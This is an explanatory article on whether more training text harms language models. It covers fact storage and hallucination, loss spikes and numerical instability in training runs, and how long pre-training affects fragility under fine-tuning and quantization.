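The theory implies, surprisingly, that a model may learn more facts if developers remove some from its training data. When Gu and colleagues trained the 410-million-parameter model on biographies of all 1.28 million people, it learned almost none of them. When they kept a random quarter of the biographies and showed each one more often, accuracy rose to 23.5%, close to the maximum for a model that had never seen the other three-quarters. Keeping 56% of the biographies raised accuracy to 39.8%, but keeping 62.5% brought it back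 to almost zero.

This is probably the best evidence for the popular idea of overload, since the model recalled fewer good facts after more were added. But it used its storage for web text instead and predicted that text well, so the extra facts didn't damage its general ability.

### Do too many facts make a model give false answers?

Language models often state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In some experiments, a lack of storage is part of the cause. In *The Cost of Compression* (2026), researchers taught a model unrelated facts by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. When they added more facts without enlarging the adapter, the model made more mistakes about the facts it had been taught. It could learn more facts before this happened if the adapter was larger or if the facts followed a pattern.

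A lack of storage explains why a model doesn't have the right answer, but not why it gives a wrong one instead of answering "I don't know". *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) offers a theoretical reason. If true statements are scattered thinly and at random among a vast number of plausible ones, a model with limited memory will tend to classify many false statements as true, along with those that are.

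Even a model with unlimited storage would get some facts wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on how often a model will make errors after pre-training on facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. The limit is roughly the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

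The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many facts appear only once in the training data, many more probably don't appear at all, and the model can only guess at those. The proof applies to any training method and any model size, so the cause here is missing evidence rather than too much text. It assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match how often things are true. Pre-training encourages this. A model could avoid these errors by answering only questions it had stored answers to and otherwise saying "I don't know".

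Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to build such a model. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that is 30% sure of an answer scores better on average by guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is, say, more than 90% confident, and taking away nine points for each wrong answer. Guessing at 30% confidence would then lose an average of six points per question.

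New facts can also cause trouble during fine-tuning. For *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues asked Google's PaLM 2-S a large set of factual questions, each 170 times with different prompts. If the model never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

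The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm if Gekhman and colleagues stopped training after five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy was highest. They did a lot of harm after 50 passes, when the model had learned everything in the set. A model fine-tuned only on unknown facts then correctly answered just 55.8% of the questions that PaLM 2-S had reliably answered before fine-tuning, down from 95.6% at the earlier stopping point. A model fine-tuned on the same number of partly known facts still answered 97.5% of those questions correctly after 50 passes.

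The model probably hadn't run out of room. The fine-tuning set contained about 6,000 questions, and even at 50 bits each, the answers would total only 300,000 bits, which a tiny model could store. The harm also spread to unrelated kinds of question. For example, training on where places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned to give answers that its existing knowledge didn't support.

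An experiment by Gekhman and colleagues supports this explanation. When half the facts in the training set were unknown to the model, its overall accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% with longer training. They then replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know". The model did not answer more than 40% of the test questions, but its accuracy on the rest stayed at 61.8% however long they trained it. They tested only one model, though, and only on short factual questions.

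The more recent *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tested self-distillation, which penalises the model during fine-tuning when its predictions move too far from those of an earlier, lightly adapted copy. The model learned new facts about as quickly as with ordinary fine-tuning and forgot far fewer old ones. The penalty doesn't give the model any extra storage, so much of the forgetting must have come from how ordinary fine-tuning changed its parameters.

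## Do bigger datasets make training runs break down?

A bigger dataset usually takes more training steps, and each step is another chance for a loss spike. Many of these sudden jumps last a step or two and do no lasting harm. If the loss never comes back down, the run has diverged, and the engineers must go back to a checkpoint (an earlier saved copy of the model) or abandon the run.

Spikes are common in large runs, but the amount of text doesn't seem to cause them. A particular passage can set one off, usually because the model was already unstable. One kind of failure appears only after long training, but researchers have prevented it by doing part of the calculation with more precise numbers.

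The best-known early case is PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters that Google described in 2022. Its loss spiked about 20 times during training. Each time, the engineers went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next few hundred batches. This worked, but the skipped batches caused spikes only when the model was in a particular state. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when the engineers trained on batches from around the spikes, starting from different checkpoints, the spikes didn't reappear.

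### How often training runs spike

The loss goes up and down a little at every step, so anyone counting spikes needs a rule for what counts as one. *K2-Horizon* compares each loss with the run's recent history:

z = (loss − recent median) / (1.4826 × typical deviation)

The recent median covers the last 1% of the run. The typical deviation is the median distance between the losses and that running median, and the factor 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends when z has stayed below 2 for three steps. For example, the loss of the largest model, with 375 billion parameters, once rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, which gave a z of about 15. Training continued unaffected.

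During training, a simpler monitor checked the largest model's recent losses every 30 minutes. It restarted the run if the loss had stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and passed 1.2 at least once. A restart went back to the latest checkpoint, at most 250 steps earlier. Engineers sometimes had to go back further, which the team calls a rollback. Both restarts and rollbacks discarded some training steps, and the team counted the spikes in those steps too.

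| Model | Training tokens | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on abandoned stretches | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 5.0 trillion | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 21.9 trillion | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 21.9 trillion | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 21.9 trillion | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36B | 21.9 trillion | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, first phase | 7.0 trillion | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
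| 375B, second phase | 8.1 trillion | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

The number of rollbacks doesn't rise with the amount of training text. The 375B model had the highest rate of rollbacks, with 13.8 per 100,000 steps in its first phase and 4.6 in its second, although it trained on less text than four of the smaller models. The 3.7B model trained on 21.9 trillion tokens with only one rollback.

Nor can the content of the text explain the differences, because some of the models trained on exactly the same batches in the same order. The 7B and 32B models are one such pair, yet the 7B had 509 spikes and 43 rollbacks, against 105 spikes and 13 rollbacks for the 32B. The 7B's learning rate was twice as high, which may be part of the reason. The 3.7B and 36B models also shared their batches, and even their learning rate, but one had 226 spikes and the other 33. (The 36B has a different design, in which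 only about 5 billion parameters work on any given token.)

In the runs that kept the learning rate at its peak, spikes became somewhat less frequent as training went on. Between 43% and 67% of them came in the first 40% of training, compared with the 40% expected if they were spread evenly. If text gradually overloaded a model, spikes should have become more frequent.

The same team's earlier *K2-V2* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 12 trillion tokens, had the vast majority of its spikes in the first 40% of training. The 0.9B model in the newer family had 91% of its spikes in the first 40%. Both models' learning rates fell during training, so *K2-Horizon* suggests that a constant high learning rate causes spikes to continue later in training. This is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis because the team didn't repeat a run with only the learning-rate schedule changed.

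Most of these spikes were minor. Half of those in the final run of the 375B model's first phase lasted four steps or fewer. The *K2-V2* engineers continued training through narrow spikes and rolled back only for wide ones, which they had found sometimes lowered a model's test scores. One wide spike began at step 84,114 of the 375B model's first phase. The loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The engineers went back about 2,000 steps, and the second attempt passed the same point without trouble.

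Rolling back a training run takes time and money, but it discards only a small part of the run. The 375B model's largest rollback discarded about 141 billion tokens of training, just under 1% of its total, and the 7B model's largest discarded 2%.

A model's abilities can also fluctuate while its training loss stays steady. After pre-training, the 3.7B model's score on one test of general knowledge fell by about 28 percentage points between two checkpoints, and its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell by about 15, without a matching spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint. This monitor tracked only the training loss, so it would not have detected either drop.

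### A spike that kept coming back

One episode in *K2-Horizon* shows how the training text and the state of the model can together cause a loss spike. Near step 199,555 of the 375B model's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from step 199,500 and soon spiked again. Over ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked between that step and step 199,542.

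Engineers then went back to step 196,000. This time, training passed the bad stretch without a spike, and so did four later restarts from step 199,500, presumably from the new checkpoint saved there. But the trouble wasn't over. The loss spiked again near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and then near step 200,520, where the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times. It got through only after a rollback to step 200,000. (The team had deliberately set no limit on restarts, since repeated failures at one step tell an engineer that the checkpoint is probably bad.)

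Five spikes within five steps of one another are unlikely to be a coincidence, so something in those batches probably helped cause them. Yet the same batches did no harm when training reached them from step 196,000. PaLM showed the same pattern in less detail. A checkpoint saved 40 steps before a spike may already contain the instability, because it stores the model's parameters and also the running averages kept by the optimiser, the part of the program that decides how far to move each parameter. Those averages are one of the main suspected causes of the instability.

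### When the optimiser reacts too late

Most language models train with Adam or its close relative AdamW. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average of the recent slopes, m, and another of their squares, v:

new m = β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × slope

new v = β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × slope²

new value = old value − learning rate × m / √v

This description leaves out some small corrections. Dividing by √v makes the steps similar in size whether a parameter's slopes are usually large or usually tiny. But v changes slowly: when β₂ is 0.999, a common setting, a slope's influence on v takes about 700 steps to halve.

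If the slopes for some parameters stay small for a long time, v shrinks, and the same slope produces a larger step. Eventually a step is so large that it overshoots the lowest point and lands higher up on the other side, where the slope is steeper, so the next step is even larger. At this point v should rise, but it is still mostly an average of the earlier, smaller slopes, so it may even keep falling while the loss climbs. It catches up only when the slopes have grown very large. The steps then shrink, and the loss comes down again.

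Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, produced such spikes without any training data. They used Adam to minimise ½θ², a bowl-shaped curve with one parameter, θ. Plain gradient descent, which multiplies the slope by a fixed learning rate, reaches the bottom smoothly at any learning rate below 2. With Adam, the loss fell steadily and then shot up, even at much lower learning rates.

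The quantity that matters here is the learning rate divided by √v. For this curve, the theory says that Adam becomes unstable when that ratio passes

2 × (1 + β₁) / (1 − β₁)

which is 38 at the usual β₁ of 0.9. In the experiments, the loss did begin to spike when the ratio reached about 38, whatever the learning rate. In one run, the ratio crossed the limit at step 782, but v went on shrinking until step 845. With much lower values of β₁ and β₂ (0.6 and 0.5), v kept up with the slopes, and the loss wobbled without spiking.

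The same thing seems to happen with real text. Bai and colleagues trained a language model with 187 million parameters on 100 billion tokens and saw several spikes with β₂ at 0.999. When they lowered β₂, there were fewer spikes. Before one spike they examined closely, the slopes in some layers had suddenly become very small, as the theory predicts.

But a slow v can't be the whole explanation. The K2 Team set β₂ to 0.95, at which an old slope loses half its influence in about 14 steps, and still recorded hundreds of spikes. Bai and colleagues proved their result only for the one-parameter curve, and they think the shape of the loss probably also contributes in large models. They also didn't have the resources to track the instability in models much above 200 million parameters.

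*K2-Horizon* found little warning before a spike. The odds that a spike was about to start roughly doubled when slopes in the last ten steps were unusually large. Large slopes earlier than that made no measurable difference, and the team notes that the late rise may be the start of the spike itself.

### Drifting scores and rounding error

Another cause lies in the model's last layer, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The model then turns the scores into probabilities:

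probability of token i = exp(score of i) / (sum of exp(score) over all tokens)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Two tokens with scores of 0 and 1 get probabilities of about 27% and 73%, and so do two tokens with scores of −1,025 and −1,024. If the computer did its arithmetic exactly, the average score could therefore drift anywhere without affecting the model.

With Adam, the average score does drift. If a model with a vocabulary of three tokens gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first token is correct, the slopes of the loss with respect to their scores are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These slopes always add up to zero, so a plain update would raise the first score, lower the others and leave the average unchanged. But Adam divides each slope by its own √v. If those divisors are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the results are −1, 1 and 2, which add up to 2, so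 the average score falls. In a real vocabulary, the divisors vary widely because some tokens are much more common than others. A small push in the same direction at every step can add up over a long run.

The drift becomes dangerous because computers round numbers. Developers usually do most of the calculation in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart. Between 1,024 and 2,048 they are 8 apart, so −1,025 and −1,024 both become −1,024. The model then loses the difference it had learned between the two tokens and gives them equal probabilities.

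### Runs that fail only after long training

Chen and colleagues studied a failure they call a time-bomb spike, which follows from this drift. The run looks normal for most of its length, then the loss starts to rise and never recovers. They trained 404-million-parameter models on 96 billion tokens, about 240 tokens per parameter or 12 times the Chinchilla amount, at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. For much of training, the loss followed a similar path at every learning rate. Then, in several of the runs with higher learning rates, the loss on held-back text stopped falling and climbed steadily. The scores in these runs had been growing at an increasing rate.

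To test whether rounding was responsible, Chen and colleagues turned to much smaller models, with 28 million parameters, and trained them on 16 billion tokens. That is about 570 tokens per parameter, 28 times the Chinchilla amount. They changed only the precision of the last layer:

- In the most precise version, the last layer stored and calculated everything in FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits.
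- In the mixed version, which is standard for large models, it stored its parameters in FP32 but rounded them to BF16 for the calculation.
- In the least precise version, it stored and calculated everything in BF16.

They ran each combination in the table five times from different random starting points. They counted a run as failed if, at three checks in a row during its second half, the loss on held-back text was at least 0.01 above its lowest value.

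| Peak learning rate | Failed, FP32 | Failed, mixed | Failed, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | not tested | not tested | 0 of 5 |
| 0.003 | not tested | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.01 | not tested | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.03 | not tested | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.1 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

At the highest learning rate, the BF16 runs failed first and the mixed runs somewhat later, while the FP32 runs stayed stable to the end. The scores also grew in the FP32 runs, but without the rounding error they did no visible harm. In the BF16 and mixed runs, the rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before the loss began to rise.

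This is the closest thing in the evidence to a model that breaks down from too much training. In a further test at the highest learning rate, the models trained on less text finished before the worst problems appeared. But the FP32 models trained on all 16 billion tokens without failing, so the amount of text alone can't explain the failures. Longer training did harm because it gave the drift more steps to build up. Repeating old text for those extra steps would presumably do the same harm.

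The remedies also suggest that rounding causes the failure. One of them, μ-centering, subtracts the average of the last layer's parameters after every step, which stops the scores from drifting together. In exact arithmetic, this would change neither the model's predictions nor, in these experiments, the way it learned. But it prevented the failure in all five mixed-precision runs at the highest learning rate, which is hard to explain unless rounding was the cause.

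Z-loss, which the PaLM team introduced, adds a penalty to the loss when the scores move too far from zero:

penalty = 0.0001 × (log of the sum of exp(score) over all tokens)²

For the two tokens with scores of 0 and 1, the penalty is about 0.0002. If both scores drift down by 1,025, the penalty rises to about 105, far more than the ordinary loss. Training therefore pushes the scores back long before they drift that far.

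Chen and colleagues propose using a simpler optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, for the last layer only. It averages recent slopes as Adam does but doesn't divide them by √v, so the slopes still add up to zero and the average score stays where it is. In the 404-million-parameter models, this kept training stable at every learning rate, including the highest, where every version of AdamW they had tuned for the last layer failed. The final loss was also competitive. In small models with the last layer entirely in BF16, training stayed stable but ended with a noticeably higher loss than with the other remedies.

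Using FP32 for the last layer is the most direct fix, but it also takes the most compute. That layer produces a score for every vocabulary token at every position in the text, so it is one of the largest calculations in the model.

These experiments show that rounding error can ruin a long run, but not how often it does so in normal training. Chen and colleagues used small batches and no weight decay (the slight shrinking of every parameter at each step) to bring the failure on, having found that larger batches and weight decay both delay it. With standard mixed precision, the small models failed only at learning rates of 0.03 and above, at least 100 times the peak rate for the K2 Team's 7B model. Small models tolerate higher learning rates than large ones, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the gap is wide. Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not fully carry over to larger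 models under more natural conditions.

The K2 Team's 3.7B model was trained on over 4,000 tokens per parameter, about seven times as many as the small models in the precision test. It used weight decay and a peak learning rate of 0.0004, and finished pre-training with one rollback.

### Can particular text set off a spike?

Individual passages clearly matter during a spike. Chen and colleagues looked for the worst single prediction at the peak of a spike in a model with 162 million parameters. It came in a text about the commemoration of a war, where the model had to complete "Commandery" after "Command". The model gave almost all the probability to "ible" as the next token. The loss on the correct token was 610, or a probability of about one in 10^265. When they replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss on the same token dropped to 12.7.

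The word "Commandery" is harmless, and a developer could hardly have known to remove it. Similar small changes elsewhere in the passage also brought the loss back down, and Chen and colleagues found no pattern in the tokens that caused trouble. This was a fast spike, which comes on suddenly and often passes, rather than a delayed failure.

They also tried to stop fast spikes by removing the text that seemed to cause them. Ignoring the tokens with unusually high loss, as few as 0.2% of the total, eliminated the major spikes, but the model then learned less well. In another test, they skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average and restored the optimiser's earlier state, but the spikes soon came back.

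Changing the model worked better than either. In the models that spiked, the normalisation layers, which keep the model's signals at a steady size, had no adjustable parameters. Chen and colleagues repeated five of these runs, letting each normalisation layer learn its own scale factors and keeping everything else the same, including the random starting point. All five original runs had fast spikes, and none of the new ones did.

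*K2-Horizon* describes a different change to these layers. In a layer with 8,192 outputs, ordinary normalisation allows a single output to reach about 90, when a typical one is around 1. The team lowered that maximum by dividing the outputs into groups and normalising each group separately, and reports that this made training much more stable. However, the 7B model used grouped normalisation and still needed 43 rollbacks.

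The strongest case for cleaning the data comes from OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers noticed that some spikes coincided with documents that repeated the same short run of tokens (an n-gram) many times, such as long strings of meaningless characters. After they filtered out such documents, spikes were less frequent but still occurred.

That fits the rest of the evidence quite well. Text like this is an effective trigger, and a model learns little from it, so a developer loses almost nothing by removing it. But removing triggers doesn't make an unstable model stable, and many triggers look like "Commandery" rather than garbage. The filter also removes a particular kind of text, whatever the size of the dataset, so its success doesn't show that developers should train on less data.

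Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, says that it trained Kimi K2 (no relation to the K2 Team's models) on 15.5 trillion tokens without any spikes. It used a different optimiser, with a limit on another set of internal scores that can grow out of control. This is the company's own account, and it depends on what counts as a spike. Under the K2 Team's rule, a rise from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step counts as a spike, though few people would notice it on a chart of the whole run. Still, Moonshot AI apparently avoided the large, lasting jumps that force engineers to return to an earlier point in training, while the K2 Team needed 40 rollbacks to train its 375B model on about the same amount of text.

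## Does long pre-training make a model easier to damage afterwards?

Long pre-training can make a model easier to damage, though the clearest cases are small models trained on thousands of tokens per parameter. Developers nearly always change a model after pre-training, by fine-tuning it or by storing its parameters with fewer bits, and the model usually loses some of its earlier ability as a result. In several experiments, models with more pre-training lost more, and a few lost so much that they ended up performing worse than models with less pre-training.

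Much of the fragility appears when developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, and they can make the model less fragile without removing any text. The amount of text may therefore not be the main cause.

### A better model that fine-tunes worse

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) is the study behind the "catastrophic overtraining" headlines. The term refers to cases where pre-training a model beyond a certain amount of text makes it perform worse after a later change, even if it kept improving until that change.

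The main evidence comes from OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens. Its developers released checkpoints from throughout the run, so Springer and colleagues could fine-tune the model from different stages of pre-training. They tried several learning rates on each checkpoint, kept the rate that worked best on the fine-tuning task, and averaged the results of three runs.

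Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints did better on every test. Springer and colleagues then trained the checkpoints to respond to requests (instruction tuning), using Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. After this, the 3-trillion-token model did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it did about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint.

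The results were more mixed when the model was taught to answer questions about images. With more pre-training, the model kept scoring higher on the image questions but also forgot more of its other abilities. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, later checkpoints ended up worse than earlier ones.

Springer and colleagues found no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. This doesn't rule out a decline with longer training, because the model saw only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2,500. If the decline depends on this ratio, the larger model would need about 17.5 trillion tokens to reach the same point. Some recent models are trained at close to that ratio, including the K2 Team's 7B model, at about 2,400 tokens per parameter.

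The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one training run, during which the learning rate fell. The final model had therefore trained on more text than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, but its learning rate had also fallen further, and either difference could have made it more fragile.

### Damaging models with random noise

To remove differences in final learning rate, Springer and colleagues trained their own models from scratch, each with a schedule that lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of the run. The models had 15 million to 90 million parameters and were trained on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text. Most of the published results come from a model with 30 million parameters, whose longest run used nearly 4,300 tokens per parameter.

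Springer and colleagues began with the simplest kind of damage. They added a small random number to every parameter and measured how much worse the model became at predicting web text. For the same amount of noise, the drop in performance grew steadily with the number of pre-training tokens. They call this progressive sensitivity.

More pre-training therefore improved the original model but also increased the harm from adding noise to it. Early in training, the improvement was larger, so the noisy model got better too. Later, the harm grew faster than the original model improved, so the noisy model got worse. Plotted against training tokens, the noisy model's perplexity forms a U shape. The bottom of the U came earlier with more noise. With very little noise, it might come only after much more training than the model received.

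Fine-tuning produced the same pattern. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the 30-million-parameter models on six datasets, including school mathematics problems, Python code and film reviews. At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, models with more pre-training lost more of their ability to predict web text. Higher learning rates did more damage and made the turning point come earlier.

A developer could fine-tune heavily pre-trained models in smaller steps, by lowering the learning rate, but the models may then learn less about the new task. When Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best on each task, very long pre-training still led to worse prediction of web text on four of the six datasets. On two, the model also did worse at the task it was learning. Whether a decline appears therefore depends partly on the task, and on whether a longer-trained model can learn it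 with smaller steps.

### Why the better model can lose more

A simple approximation helps explain how a better model can end up worse. It appears in Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature

Forgetting here means the rise in the loss on pre-training text. Distance is how far fine-tuning moves the parameters, treated as one point in a space with a dimension for each parameter. Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes in the direction of that move. The formula leaves out the slope itself because it is small near the end of pre-training. A move of the same distance therefore causes more forgetting if the model starts at the bottom of a narrow valley than if it starts at the bottom of a wide one. Sharpness is the general name for high curvature, as in a narrow valley.

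Suppose that a later checkpoint has a slightly lower loss than an earlier one but five times the curvature. These numbers are invented to show the effect:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before fine-tuning | 2.50 | 2.45 |
| Curvature | 4 | 20 |
| Loss after moving 0.05 | 2.505 | 2.475 |
| Loss after moving 0.10 | 2.52 | 2.55 |

After a short move, the later checkpoint is still better. After a move twice as long, it has lost 0.10 and the earlier one only 0.02, so the later checkpoint is now worse. The two perform equally well at a distance of about 0.08. This is why stronger noise or a higher fine-tuning learning rate makes the turning point come earlier.

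The formula is only reliable for small moves. Watts and colleagues compared its predictions with the measured loss of 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on program code. It usually overestimated forgetting, and it was less accurate for models with more pre-training and for higher fine-tuning learning rates. The researchers treat it as a rough upper limit.

Springer and colleagues also studied why sensitivity would increase at all, using a model simple enough to analyse exactly. The model multiplies its input by two tables of numbers in turn, and training teaches it a series of patterns one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If someone then adds random noise to both tables, learning one more pattern of strength σ changes the expected error by

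2dγ²σ − σ²

where d is the number of patterns and γ² is the variance of the noise. The σ² is the error that the model removes by learning the pattern. The other term is the added cost of the noise, which arises because each table multiplies the noise in the other, so larger learned numbers amplify it.

With 100 patterns and a noise variance of 0.01, learning a pattern of strength σ changes the noisy model's error by 2σ − σ². A pattern of strength 5 therefore lowers the error by 15, while a pattern of strength 1 raises it by 1. Once training reaches patterns weaker than 2, each new one makes the noisy model worse, even though it would improve the model without noise.

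A similar result provably holds for fine-tuning in the same simple linear model. If the new task differs enough from the old one, longer pre-training eventually makes the fine-tuned model worse at the old task. A penalty for moving away from the starting point delays this, but the model then learns less of the new task. The proof shows that the effect can occur without any bug or bad data, but it doesn't establish when a language model, which isn't linear, would reach that stage.

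### What happens when the learning rate falls

In a later study, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that much of the effect comes instead from lowering the learning rate. This lets the model settle at a sharper point, where small changes to its weights increase its error more.

The reasoning starts from the same kind of one-parameter bowl as the work on loss spikes, but with an adjustable curvature s, so the loss is ½sθ². The slope is sθ, and one step of plain gradient descent gives

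new θ = (1 − learning rate × s) × old θ

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 30, the multiplier is −2, so each step overshoots and ends twice as far from the bottom. The limit on curvature is 2 divided by the learning rate, which is 20 here. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 raises the limit to 200, so training can settle in the same bowl.

In experiments on other neural networks, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about this limit and then stay near it. Language models train with AdamW on small batches, so the same limit needn't apply exactly to them. Rofin and colleagues therefore looked for the pattern in real language models. Calculating a large model's sharpness directly would take too much computation, so they added random noise to the parameters and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They checked this substitute against the true sharpness of a model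 with 14 million parameters.

The developers of two of the five models studied, SmolLM3 (a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face) and Apertus 8B (a Swiss model), kept the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and lowered it only near the end. In both models, the estimated sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate fell. If the amount of text were driving the increase, sharpness should have climbed throughout pre-training.

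Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints from different stages of pre-training, each for the same number of steps. Forgetting jumped at the point in pre-training when the learning rate began to fall. From that point, fine-tuning also began to change the model's internal representations of text more.

The timing is good evidence, since the developers chose when to lower the learning rate. But Rofin and colleagues didn't train matching models with and without the decay, and they acknowledge they can't strictly claim cause and effect. They also held the fine-tuning learning rate fixed across checkpoints, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the forgetting a developer could avoid by choosing a lower rate for the final model.

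A lower learning rate seems to help. Rofin and colleagues compared fine-tuning runs of four models, each with about 1 billion parameters, that had reached the same training loss. Runs with a lower learning rate kept more of the model's general ability. The researchers attribute this to the size of individual steps. Doubling the size of a step changes the model's internal representations about twice as much but lowers the loss by less than twice as much, so larger steps change the model more for the same progress on the new task. Starting from a sharper checkpoint had the same effect as using larger steps.

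This also means that limited storage can't account for all of the forgetting, though it may contribute. If a model forgot only because its parameters were full of web text and it had to discard some to learn anything new, the size of the fine-tuning steps shouldn't matter much, since the model would have the same amount of room whatever their size.

### Training models to be less fragile

If sharpness causes the problem, training a model to be less sharp should reduce it. Watts and colleagues tested this in over 80 pre-training runs and 3,500 fine-tuning runs. Their results could have contradicted the proposed mechanism, but they aren't an independent confirmation of the original finding, because the team includes three of the researchers who first reported catastrophic overtraining.

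The main method was sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM. At each step, the program moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that raises the loss, calculates the slope there, then returns to the starting point and uses that slope for the real update. In a narrow valley, even a small move uphill reaches steep ground, so the update pushes the model towards wider valleys. Calculating two slopes instead of one roughly doubles the computing needed for each step.

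SAM reduced forgetting in a model with 60 million parameters that was pre-trained on 192 billion tokens. Watts and colleagues fine-tuned a standard model and a SAM model on program code until both did equally well on it. The loss on web text rose by 0.5 in the standard model and by 0.1 in the SAM model, which is 80% less forgetting. The benefit was smallest when the models were fine-tuned on general instructions, probably because that text was closer to the web pages used in pre-training.

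When Watts and colleagues compared models with the same loss before fine-tuning, the SAM models still forgot less, so SAM was not simply holding back learning. The researchers also found lower curvature in the SAM models along the direction that fine-tuning took.

The same experiments support part of the original claim. Standard models became more sensitive as pre-training went from 12 billion to 192 billion tokens, and SAM's advantage grew. Curvature also rose with more tokens in the models trained for flatness with SAM, but more slowly.

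Higher peak learning rates and shorter decay periods also reduced forgetting, though they sometimes made the model slightly worse before fine-tuning. For example, lowering the learning rate over the last 20% of the run gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning, so a developer who judged the models only at that stage would choose that one, even though it was more fragile. The shortest decay tested, 5%, gave the best balance between learning program code and remembering web text.

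To see whether the method worked on a larger model, Watts and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on 50 billion more while its learning rate fell. One version used the standard method and the other used SAM for this stage only. Before fine-tuning, the standard version was very slightly ahead, with an average test score of 43.2 against 42.9. They then compared how far the scores fell:

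| Later change to the 1-billion-parameter model | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on MusicPile (music) | no improvement |
| Storing parameters with 4 bits each | 40% |

(The paper reports an improvement on all four fine-tuning datasets in one sentence, but its conclusion lists MusicPile as an exception.) These percentages measure falls in test scores, so they aren't directly comparable with the 80% for the smaller model. Still, a brief extra stage made a model trained on about 4,000 tokens per parameter noticeably sturdier, so more training can evidently make a model less fragile if it is the right kind.

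### Storing a model with fewer bits

Quantization gives a cleaner test of fragility than fine-tuning, because the model doesn't learn anything new. To quantize a model, developers round each 16-bit parameter to one of a few permitted values. Using 4 bits allows only 16 values and shrinks the model to about a quarter of its size. This rounding happens once, after training, so it differs from the rounding errors that can build up and ruin a training run. It moves every parameter slightly, as random noise does, so it should damage a sharper model more.

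Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that it does more harm to models with more pre-training. They trained models with 30 million to 220 million parameters on 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens, then rounded the parameters. The following formula fitted the increase in loss well:

added loss = C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits kept for each parameter. C, a, b and c are positive constants. a and b turned out to be similar, so the damage depends roughly on the number of tokens per parameter. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor.

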